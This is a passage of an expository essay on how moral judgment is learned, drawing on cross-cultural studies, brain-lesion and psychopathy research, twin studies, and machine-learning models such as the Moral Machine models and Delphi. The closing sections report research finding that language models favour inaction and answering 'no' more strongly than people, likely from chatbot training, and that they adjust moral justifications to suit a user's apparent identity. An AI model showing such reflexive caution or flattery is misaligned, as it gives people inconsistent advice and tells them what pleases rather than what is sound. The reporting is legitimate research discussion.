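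These participants were volunteers who had found the Moral Machine website, so all had internet access, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated. Participants from different countries may therefore resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do. They also approved of the push about five times as often as Mikhail's participants, which suggests that the percentages depend a lot on who answers and how the question is asked. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several, so website visitors may be a poor guide to people in small-scale societies. Even if the order of the three cases were universal, Railton could still argue that people everywhere learn it from similar experience.

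### Morality as a cultural inheritance

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks researchers misread this kind of evidence because they use "culture" in two senses. It can mean whatever differs between groups, or it can mean information that people inherit from others by learning. Either can occur without the other, since people can inherit the same information everywhere, and groups can differ for other reasons. *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) asks whether morality is a "cognitive gadget", her term for a mental skill that people build during childhood from simpler innate parts, using what earlier generations have passed on. Reading is a clear example. Heyes says she has so far failed to find out whether morality is another.

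Her argument depends on the difference between learning *about* other people and learning *from* them. Children learn to recognise faces by looking at people, and would learn just as well if those people could not recognise anyone. They are learning about people, not acquiring a skill from them. But they have to learn to read aloud from someone who can already read.

Moral learning can be of either kind. A boy who hits his sister and sees her cry learns about the effects of hitting. If he keeps all the sweets and his aunt looks upset because she thinks he should share, he learns from her. She doesn't have to be teaching him, or even know that he has noticed. Heyes describes morality as "leaking" from adults in this way. In a study she cites, parents looking at a picture book with their children said that people should help outsiders as often as they said people should help members of their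 own group. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own group, probably without realizing it.

Whether children learn moral rules from others or work them out for themselves matters because only rules learned from others can evolve culturally. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to remove the cyanide from bitter manioc, a method that no child could discover alone without risking death. A useful moral rule could likewise spread and improve over generations without anyone understanding why it works. If so, the fact that a rule suits human life well would not be evidence that it is in our genes. Lew-Levy's interviews show that the two kinds of learning can be hard to distinguish. The Bandongo who received instruction clearly learned from others, but a BaYaka child who watches adults share might be copying their norm or working out for herself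 what sharing achieves.

Nativists such as Haidt can accept most of this, because they already think culture builds on innate foundations. Several leading theorists of cultural evolution, including Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, also think people have innate social instincts such as sympathy. On their view, life in groups with norms favoured people who were genetically inclined to follow norms and get along. If they are right, we would expect children everywhere to become responsive to norms at similar ages, as House found.

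Heyes objects that these theorists assume the change was genetic without showing it. Children in every society benefit when they do what adults approve of, and they could learn to follow norms from that experience. She thinks that to support nativism, researchers should show that an ability varies with particular genes and not with experience, or that children's experience is too poor to teach it. That demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to her own hypothesis, because nobody can say whether children's experience is enough to teach them norms until someone records what children in several societies see and hear.

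### Weights and concern

The evidence that people learn many of their moral rules is strong, since the rules vary between societies and children come to follow the local ones on a fairly predictable schedule. Societies also differ in how much weight custom gives to different people's welfare. Lew-Levy and colleagues report that BaYaka who have food are obliged to share it with anyone who asks, whereas Bandongo treat food as the family's property and mostly barter it with other families or sell it to them. According to an ethnographic report that Sperber quotes, villagers on Yasawa find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in the village.

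Caring less about distant people may be widespread. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn wrongs less severely if they happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of them. How steeply concern falls with distance could still be learned. These results do not measure *w* directly, because someone may condemn a distant theft less while caring just as much about the victim. None of the games or stories can isolate concern either, because where custom requires people to feed their neighbours, a generous person and a merely obedient one will behave alike.

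Heyes discusses one possible ingredient of concern for others, the tendency to feel other people's emotions. She thinks babies learn to cry when others cry because they associate the sound with their own distress. In a study she cites, newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at those of other newborns, but Geraci and colleagues cite evidence for the opposite pattern, so this is unsettled. In another study Heyes cites, adults played a game in which they saw someone smile while they were grimacing, or the reverse. After only 16 such experiences, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. This suggests that experience can quickly change how people react to others' feelings, but changing someone's facial reactions is very different from making them care about others.

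Heyes also answers the worry that learned kindness would fade once the rewards stopped. Rats and pigeons often keep doing what used to bring food long after the food stops, especially if it came only some of the time. Praise for sharing is also irregular, and when a father stops praising his daughter for it, her playmates may still be pleased with her. This could explain a lasting habit of sharing, but not why she would mind if a playmate were unhappy for a reason unrelated to sharing.

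More promising evidence comes from changing children's experience within one society. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes a mentoring programme that made children in middle childhood more prosocial than a control group, apparently because they spent more time with a kind adult and became attached to that adult. The difference was still there two years later. The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues would predict roughly this result, but the children probably cared about somebody before the programme began.

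Comparing societies may never reveal where that first concern comes from. Childcare customs differ enormously, but in every society the babies who survive have had someone to feed them, carry them and keep them warm. Concern should therefore appear everywhere, whether it is innate or babies learn it from being looked after.

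## Evidence from people in whom moral concern fails to develop

Some people grow up in ordinary, loving families and still show little concern for anyone. If one process produced both knowledge of moral rules and concern for others, the two should be impaired together. Cases where only one is impaired suggest that separate processes produce them, and the other impairments in those people may indicate what the missing capacity depends on.

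### Injuries in adulthood and infancy

The clearest cases involve the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes a patient known as EVR, who was prudent and responsible until surgery for a brain tumour at 35 left this area damaged on both sides. He lost his job because he had become unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, and had to move in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as most people on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

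People injured as adults largely keep their moral knowledge. They can state the rules and solve social problems in a laboratory, even if they act unwisely outside it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six such patients, all with severely diminished empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The patients were unusually willing to harm one person to save several in cases like the footbridge. But they rejected selfish harm, such as pushing an annoying boss off a building, about as often as healthy people did, even though they had lost much of the feeling that normally accompanies such judgments.

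In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered their injuries before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, had been run over at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. At three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and attacked people. She later had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other, a man of 23, had a tumour removed from the right side of his brain at three months. He became a petty thief, threatened people and neglected the child he had fathered. Neither showed guilt or remorse.

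Both had stable homes, college-educated parents and well-adjusted siblings, and their general intelligence was normal. But unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about hypothetical moral problems. They approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as 10-year-olds typically do. Anderson's team concluded that the two had probably never acquired the moral knowledge that people injured as adults keep.

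This suggests that people need this part of the brain more to acquire moral knowledge than to retain it. Someone injured after 35 years of learning can still draw on moral knowledge that someone injured at three months never had a chance to acquire.

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in a larger study, *Arrested development*, of people injured in the vmPFC at 16 or younger. Ulu (2014) reports in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* that the researchers compared eight such people with nine who had early damage elsewhere in the brain, the six adult patients from the 2007 study and 12 healthy people. All the participants answered yes-or-no questions about what they would do in 50 hypothetical situations.

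The people with early vmPFC injuries were much more willing than any other group to break a moral rule or hurt someone for their own benefit. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014). Those injured before age five gave the most selfish answers, followed by those injured at school age.

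Like the other groups, however, the patients usually approved of lying to save others from physical harm. Taber-Thomas's team took this as a sign that they appreciated other people's welfare but gave it too little weight against their own. A low welfare weight *w* would explain both this answer and their abnormal ones. A lie that costs you 1 and saves other people 50 is worth telling at any *w* above 0.02. Cheating someone out of 50 to gain 20 is worth it at any *w* below 0.4. Someone with a weight of 0.1 would therefore do both. But the patients might also have approved of the helpful lie because they knew it was the expected answer.

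### What the brain injuries can establish

Eight patients is a small sample, and comparing earlier with later childhood injuries divides it further. The injuries also differ. The woman in the 1999 report had damage on both sides of the brain, mostly towards the bottom, while the man had damage only on the right, much of it higher up. Neurologists are more likely to hear about an injured child who starts stealing than about one who grows up without trouble, so published cases may exaggerate the usual effects.

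Even if the effect is real, the damaged area may not be where moral learning happens. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need normal contact with the vmPFC to develop. An early injury would then disrupt a whole network. This would help explain why vmPFC damage has worse effects when it occurs early, although children often recover better than adults from injuries elsewhere in the brain. For example, children who lose the left half of the cerebral cortex often regain a good deal of language.

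A girl who behaves badly from the age of three loses friends, spends her teens in treatment centres and misses much of the ordinary experience from which others learn, so her behaviour could also have caused some of her ignorance.

The 1999 patients also had problems outside morality. In a gambling task, they kept choosing from decks that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Most people begin to sweat slightly before choosing from one of these decks. These two never did, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. Both were also poor at learning to solve a puzzle through practice. Anderson's team suggested that the injuries had disrupted the brain's control of reward and punishment. This fits the view that moral knowledge is learned, and gives little support to a separate moral faculty. The two patients had learned to read, spell and do arithmetic, so they had not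 lost the ability to learn in general.

### How another person's distress could teach

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Most people with psychopathy have no visible brain damage. The psychologist James Blair proposed that they lack a response to distress that normally restrains aggression and teaches people that harm is bad. He based this theory on a similar response in many social animals, which stop attacking when an opponent shows signs of submission.

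In *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) explain how a child learns to avoid hurting others. A sad or frightened face catches his attention, makes his heart beat faster and tends to make him freeze. When he hits his sister and she cries, he finds her crying unpleasant. After this happens several times, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant too, so he is less likely to do it. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes the victim's distress as a punishment for the child who caused it.

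The equation for learning from rewards shows why a weak response to other people's distress would matter. If a boy's reward signal from his sister's crying is only −1 instead of −10, the value he attaches to hitting never falls below −1, however often he makes her cry. On Blair's theory, people with psychopathy had a weak signal as children, and more experience of hurting others would not have made up for it. Models of moral learning have to assume some initial source of concern, and the response to others' distress is a plausible candidate.

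Nichols objected that the theory explains why some things seem bad but not why some acts seem wrong. An earthquake causes great distress, and people find the thought of it unpleasant, but nobody thinks the earthquake did anything wrong. Blair's later theory adds roles for the amygdala, which associates events with good and bad outcomes, and for a part of the frontal lobes that uses those associations to make decisions. It also adds a separate system that responds to anger, to explain how people learn conventions. Nichols's objection still limits what distress alone can explain, because to judge that an act is wrong, a child also has to understand who caused the harm and, often, whether they meant to.

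### Do psychopathic people know that harm is wrong?

Blair tested his theory in 1995 with a task that psychologists had developed for children. It tests whether people distinguish moral wrongs that hurt a victim, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. From about the age of three, children say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would not. They can also apply the distinction to nonsense words. If "X has done dool and made Y cry", children treat dool as a moral wrong, but if the teacher only told X off, they treat it as a breach of convention.

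If children learn this distinction from victims' distress, people with psychopathy should have trouble drawing it. The psychopathic offenders in Blair's small sample did, but they made an unexpected mistake. As Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that conventional offences would still be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. Someone indifferent to victims should make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is fine whenever the teacher permits it. One explanation is that the offenders condemned everything because that seemed the safest way to make a good impression.

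Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to prevent this by making 109 prisoners choose between the two categories. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but some psychopathic traits and IQ did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Their result considerably weakens the evidence from the 1995 task, though it does not show whether the prisoners cared about the difference they could recognise.

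Children with autism provide some evidence in Blair's favour. They often have difficulty working out what other people think, but they pass the moral/conventional task, and their reactions to facial expressions seem largely intact compared with those of children of the same mental age. A child can apparently learn that hitting differs from talking in class without being good at modelling other minds. This is a problem for the view that moral learning depends mostly on predicting other people's behaviour.

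Other tests have found only small differences in psychopathic people's moral judgments. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples, totaling 4,376 participants who had judged dilemmas like the footbridge or ranked reasons for a moral decision. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14. At that level, a person with an above-average psychopathy score has about a 54% chance of giving more unusual answers than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. For the ranking tests alone it was 0.10, which is described as significant in the paper's abstract, although the p-value in the results section is 0.11.

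The average may understate how different people with severe psychopathy are. Only seven of the samples, with 373 people, came from prisons or other forensic settings, while most of the rest were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires. The researchers also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of poor moral judgment. Someone might choose the sacrifice because the lives saved matter a great deal to him, or because pushing a man to his death does not bother him much, and we can't tell which from his answer.

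Questions about selfish acts separate the groups better. Taber-Thomas's team reanalysed an earlier study of prisoners and found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to break rules or hurt people for their own benefit. Marshall and colleagues separately found that people with higher psychopathy scores said preventing harm mattered less to their moral judgments (a correlation of −0.26), while the correlation for loyalty to one's group was only −0.07. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, also found that psychopathy among 222 male prisoners was associated with less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for the other values they asked about.

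People can answer many of these questions by saying what society thinks. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers asked some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and were not designed to isolate judgments about distressing a victim. If so, good answers to them are not strong evidence against Blair. Young offenders with psychopathic traits seem to differ from their peers on more kinds of moral question than adult offenders with such traits do. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggest that the adults may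 have matured or learned what sounds acceptable.

The evidence that people can know most of the rules without much concern is therefore stronger than the evidence that a lack of concern prevents them from learning the rules. Someone like the carer who steals from a confused patient is at least a realistic possibility.

### Inheritance and warmth

Studies of twins can show whether a lack of concern runs in families because of genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. A simple estimate of how much genes contribute to differences in a trait is

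heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If the correlations were 0.7 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 60%. This assumes that parents do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

In 2005 Essi Viding, Blair and their colleagues published a study of about 3,700 pairs of 7-year-old twins in England and Wales. Teachers rated the children's callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings. Genes explained about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the average child. Antisocial behaviour was more heritable in callous children (81%) than in other children (30%), so the two groups may behave badly for different reasons.

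Upbringing can still affect a highly heritable trait. Heritability describes the causes of differences among the children in a study, most of whom had adequate care, so we can infer little from it about the effects of neglect or unusually good care. A heritable trait can also affect a child by changing how other people respond; for example, a baby who rarely smiles back may get fewer smiles.

Adoption helps to separate these influences. Luke Hyde, Rebecca Waller and their colleagues reported on 561 adoptive families in 2016. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. But children whose adoptive mothers gave them more praise and encouragement at 18 months were less callous, and this kind of parenting also reduced the effect of the inherited risk. (The biological mothers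 had carried the children through pregnancy, so not all of that risk was necessarily genetic.)

Waller's team found further evidence in 2018 by comparing 227 pairs of identical twins. The twin who received less warmth and harsher treatment tended to be more callous. Genes cannot explain differences within these pairs, but the parents may have been responding to the callousness, since it is harder to be warm towards a child who doesn't seem to care.

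Warmth might help by giving a child another reason to attend to people's feelings. A girl who is barely troubled by her brother's crying may still love her father's attention, notice that he is pleased when she comforts her brother, and gradually take on some of his concern. This is possible in Kleiman-Weiner's model as long as she gives her father some weight. She might instead learn to act kind only when he is watching, and parents or teachers filling in a questionnaire would have trouble telling the difference.

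### An early response to other people's feelings

These cases suggest that learning to care depends on an early response to others' feelings, which experience then connects to particular acts and people. The response could itself be partly learned, as Heyes suggests, and genes could affect how easily babies learn it. Whether or not it is learned, a child with a weak response would miss much of what other children learn from ordinary family life.

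The evidence for this hypothesis is suggestive but indirect. Patients with early injuries show that a loving home is sometimes not enough for moral concern to develop, but nobody measured how these patients responded to distress as babies. Adults with strong psychopathic traits tend to react less to others' distress and recognise it less accurately, but years of hurting people could have dulled their reactions. That explanation is less plausible for children who show callous traits at age two or seven.

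A broader problem with learning from punishment would explain many of the same facts. The injured woman ignored scolding as well as other people's feelings, and Blair himself now thinks that psychopathy involves trouble learning the results of one's actions as well as trouble learning from distress. To separate these explanations, researchers could test how well young children learn to avoid a button that makes another child cry and one that loses them a sticker, then follow the children for several years. If a weak response to distress is the cause, poor learning about the first button should predict later callousness even in children who learn normally about the second.

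Discomfort at other people's distress might be necessary for learning to care, but not enough. A carer who takes cash from a patient who will never notice won't see any distress. The thought of taking it may still make her uncomfortable if taking things has upset people in the past, but to act from concern she would also have to mind that the patient is worse off.

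## Machines trained on human moral judgments

Nativists argue that general-purpose learning could not pick out people's moral rules from examples. Engineers have since trained general-purpose learners on millions of human moral judgments. Nobody gave these programs a moral grammar or a readiness to react to suffering, so whatever they get right must come from the examples or the way their designers presented those examples. The programs are a good test of how much moral judgment is learnable in principle, but a much weaker test of how children learn it.

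### Eight decisions each

The largest collection of such examples comes from the Moral Machine, the website that also gathered trolley verdicts from 42 countries. A visitor typically sees 13 dilemmas per session, in which a self-driving car must either stay on course and hit one group or swerve and hit another. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. People in more than 200 countries and territories have made about 40 million of these decisions.

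Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the idea of learned welfare weights to this data. Their model breaks each character into abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone who survives. The model calculates the probability of swerving from the difference in value between swerving and staying, using the formula that Kleiman-Weiner's earlier model uses for helping, with β set to 1.

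Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 1.0 to being young and 0.4 to being a doctor, and must choose between saving a child and saving a doctor who differ in no other way. If saving the child means swerving, she will swerve with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

One person's 13 answers are too few to estimate 18 separate weights, so the model assumes that members of a group resemble each other. One Dane's answers then improve its estimates for other Danes. The model also learns which weights go together. Someone who puts a high value on infants, for instance, probably puts a high value on pregnant women too. Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight decisions from each of up to 128 people and had it predict five more from each. Its predictions were better than those of versions that ignored individual differences or treated each person in isolation. In a separate analysis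 of 22,451 American decisions, people took longer over the dilemmas that the model rated as close to even.

The model learned from at most 1,024 decisions. So few were enough because the researchers had already specified which features it should use.

### What a neural network found

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) trained a small neural network on about 12.5 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should spare. For each dilemma, the network received 42 numbers covering who stood on each side, which side the car was heading for and who was crossing legally. The numbers did not indicate that boys and girls are both young, or that a dog is not human. The researchers compared the network with simpler models whose principles anyone can read, testing them all on decisions not used in training.

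| Model | What it takes into account | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One weight for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| Expanded | The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | Any pattern it can find in the 42 numbers | 77.4% |

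No model could predict individual decisions with close to 100% accuracy, because people disagree. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) later analysed 15.2 million decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* and calculated that always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma would be correct 80.4% of the time. Their network was correct 76.8% of the time on the same data, which is 88% of the way from chance (50%) to that maximum.

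The network beat the best set of principles by only about one percentage point, but the researchers could use its predictions to find where the principles went wrong. In one dilemma, a car will hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally unless it swerves into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of people chose to save the woman. The network predicted 80%, and the expanded model predicted 41%. The expanded model had learned a penalty for crossing illegally and another for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to follow something closer to a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally. A similar preference for the young appeared when the two sides differed mainly in age. Adding these two contrasts and four others to the expanded model raised its accuracy to 77.1%.

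The researchers could have looked for the principles' mistakes by comparing them with people's answers directly. But answers contain noise, and on average

(answer − model)² = (true tendency − model)² + noise,

so the largest gaps may be mostly noise. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. With 649 answers this can't be ordinary bad luck, and I suspect a fault in the data. The network, which had learned from all the other dilemmas, predicted 17%. Once a network's own errors are smaller than the noise, it is a better guide to what people tend to think than their answers to a single dilemma.

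By repeating the comparison, Agrawal and colleagues found exceptions to the new rules. People were less inclined to save criminals over animals than to save other humans over animals. In a test with new participants, people chose criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they chose other humans over dogs. Participants also tended to excuse children who crossed illegally, unless an adult was crossing with them. After four rounds of such additions to the readable model, it predicted decisions as accurately as the network.

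The Moral Machine's designers had used the same six contrasts to construct the dilemmas, so the network may have partly learned how the website worked. This objection applies less to the findings about criminals and children, because the designers had not planned them and they mostly held up in new experiments.

The principled models were more accurate than the network when trained on as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment might collect. The network overtook them only after about 100,000 decisions. When the researchers gave it the six contrasts as extra inputs, its accuracy improved on small datasets but not on large ones, apparently because it could learn the contrasts from enough examples. So a learner with enough experience can do without built-in moral categories. But a child who saw ten such dilemmas answered every day would need 27 years to see 100,000, so a nativist can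 argue that children need some categories in advance. The obvious reply is that children learn the difference between people and animals, or between young and old, from ordinary life and not from moral verdicts.

### Delphi

Delphi, the program that learned from 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, had to work from sentences instead of the 42 numbers used to describe laboratory problems. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built it from a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, which had already learned from a lot of web text and from common-sense questions. They then trained it on judgments from several existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers, most of them white Americans, supplied the judgments.

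Delphi could adjust to context surprisingly well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time. The best score for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from the same period, was 75.4%.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The 92.8% figure, the one most often quoted for Delphi, matches the average of two tests in which other online workers rated its worded answers as plausible (91.2% and 94.3%). When Delphi had to classify acts as good, bad or up to the individual, it agreed with the annotators 80.4% of the time, whereas always picking the most common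 category would have scored 40.6%. Delphi had also been trained on other examples from the same datasets, while GPT-4 was given none. The comparison shows that training on these judgments helps a model predict more of them, but it isn't a fair test of which model understands morality better.

In one experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data, or roughly 1,700 examples, compared with 93.2% after training on the full set. The underlying language model had apparently already learned most of what Delphi needed from text that nobody had labelled as moral instruction.

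#### Where it went wrong

The preprint lists some of Delphi's odd failures. Delphi called practising the drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website also got racist and sexist answers, and within days it carried a disclaimer.

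Delphi labeled torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but labeled torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and the cat suffers equally in both cases. Someone who objected because of the cat's suffering would judge both cases the same way. Delphi seems to have responded to the words "if others don't see it", which often accompany harmless acts.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi would agree that 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases overall and in 6% of cases about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been accurate descriptions of rights that people are unjustly denied in practice.

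The researchers tried two ways of repairing Delphi. Retraining it with about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, roughly halved the disagreements over rights. They also built a hybrid that combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". For "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on its parts and on paraphrases, and adds the verdicts of the rules. The verdict on "achieve a greater good" is positive, and nearly all the others are negative. An algorithm then discards the verdicts that fit worst with the rest, and the final answer is negative. Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid did 3.7% better on questions designed to make Delphi err and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

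#### Averaging opinions

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early audit of Delphi, rejected the description of the system as a model of what people believe and called it an inconsistent model of what they ought to do. Talat, Blix and colleagues develop the objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. The average worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no such answer, so there is no reason to think that the average opinion is right. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a program trained on their judgments could learn those views and present them as ethics.

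Talat and colleagues add that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi labels drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy "bad", but doing so is unwise rather than immoral. When annotators disagree, a description of their views should include the disagreement, but a program that issues verdicts has to leave it out or give contradictory verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues reply that people can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981, and nobody accuses its staff of telling people what is right. Jiang and colleagues accept that some viewpoints are lost, and think this is unavoidable in any system that learns from many annotators.

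Comparing Delphi to a survey defends it less well than its developers suggest. A survey might report that 70% of people disapprove of something, so readers can see that 30% don't. Delphi answers "it's wrong", which is what a person would say to condemn the act. Showing how the annotators had split would have met much of this objection. The objection matters less to whether moral judgments can be learned. A program that accurately predicted what American online workers condemn would be evidence about learning even if the workers were mistaken. Whether machines should take such judgments as their target is a separate question.

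### Moral categories inside language models

Current language models answer moral questions without training like Delphi's, and people often like the answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) cites a study in which people rated a model's moral advice at least as good as a professional ethicist's. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether such answers reflect organised moral concepts inside the models or only superficially imitate moral language.

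They tested 14 openly available models using moral foundations theory, which grew out of Haidt and Joseph's prepared reactions. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. When a language model processes a text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers, ***h***. Yu and colleagues gave each model short stories about violations of each foundation and recorded these lists. For care, they calculated

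***v*** = average ***h*** for care stories − average ***h*** for the other stories,

and rescaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction in the model's internal space. Multiplying ***v*** and ***h*** entry by entry and adding up the products shows how far a new text lies in the care direction.

The researchers then tried the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. Posts labelled as being about care tended to lie further along the care direction, and similarly for the other foundations. The pattern was present in models trained only to predict text, and later training to follow instructions changed parts of it. To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers added a multiple of ***v*** to ***h*** while a model was producing its answer. Its moral judgments shifted in predictable ways, which is hard to explain if the models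 don't use the directions.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the imitation hypothesis, in which a model has only stock phrases. I am less sure that the results support moral foundations theory over theories that reduce morality to harm, because the researchers chose the five categories and sorted the stories into them. Stories about injuries and stories about disloyalty use different words and describe different events, so a good language model should be able to distinguish them, just as it could distinguish stories about cooking from stories about gardening. A fairer test would use each rival theory's own categories and compare how well they predict the models' judgments.

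The result is relevant to innateness because a network can recover the categories from text without the preparation that Haidt and Joseph attribute to evolution. But people wrote the text, and if evolution did prepare their minds this way, the categories would show up in their writing.

#### Biases that people have less strongly

Language models can agree with people on average and still differ from them systematically. In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on the wording of the question.

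A model biased towards answering "no" can give contradictory moral advice. It might say "no" when asked whether you should report a colleague who has been falsifying expenses, and "no" again when asked in a new conversation whether you should keep quiet about him. People in the study did not show this bias.

People's preference for inaction is familiar from act-based rules, and a model could easily pick it up from human text. It is less obvious why models show it more strongly than people do. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no". Perhaps the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious ones, and "no" usually sounds cautious. If so, the biases partly reflect what raters find acceptable in a chatbot,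 and it would be a mistake to read them as discoveries about human morality.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and her colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence in language models. A model performs well morally if it gives appropriate answers, but it has moral competence only if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that relies on something else, such as a familiar phrase, may fail when the phrase and the relevant consideration don't appear together. Haas and her colleagues therefore want tests designed to expose imitation, along with tests of whether models can handle many considerations at once and cope with moral disagreement between communities.

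One way to test for imitation is to change a detail that should make no difference. Delphi failed such a test when it rated killing a bear as wrong but not killing "an ugly bear". Another is to change something that should matter and see whether the answer changes as it should. Delphi did better on this test. When researchers added context to a simple situation, its judgments always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time. Neither test is enough by itself, because a program that gave the same answer to everything would pass every test of the first kind, and one that reacted to every added word would pass many of the second.

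Testers also need cases that are not in the model's training data. Philosophers and journalists have written about the footbridge case so often that a model could simply reproduce the usual verdict. Yu and colleagues also mention evidence that models change their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity, and that models' verdicts on concrete cases do not always fit the principles they endorse. The moral ventriloquism hypothesis would predict both findings.

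Most tests also make the task easier by selecting the relevant facts in advance. A typical vignette is four sentences long, and nearly every detail matters. Daniel Kilov, Aaron Snoswell, Seth Lazar and their colleagues tested how much this helps. They compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, scoring them on whether they noticed the relevant features, weighed them sensibly, gave reasons, reached a coherent judgment and recognised when they needed more information. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

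A model asked whether a carer in a care home may take money from a confused patient will give an excellent answer. The same model might be asked to plan next week's rota from three weeks of shift notes about meals, laundry, visitors and medication, in which one patient keeps asking where her purse has gone. A competent person would notice the purse and stop. The Moral Machine data entirely remove the task of noticing what matters, since the 42 numbers include almost nothing except what might matter.

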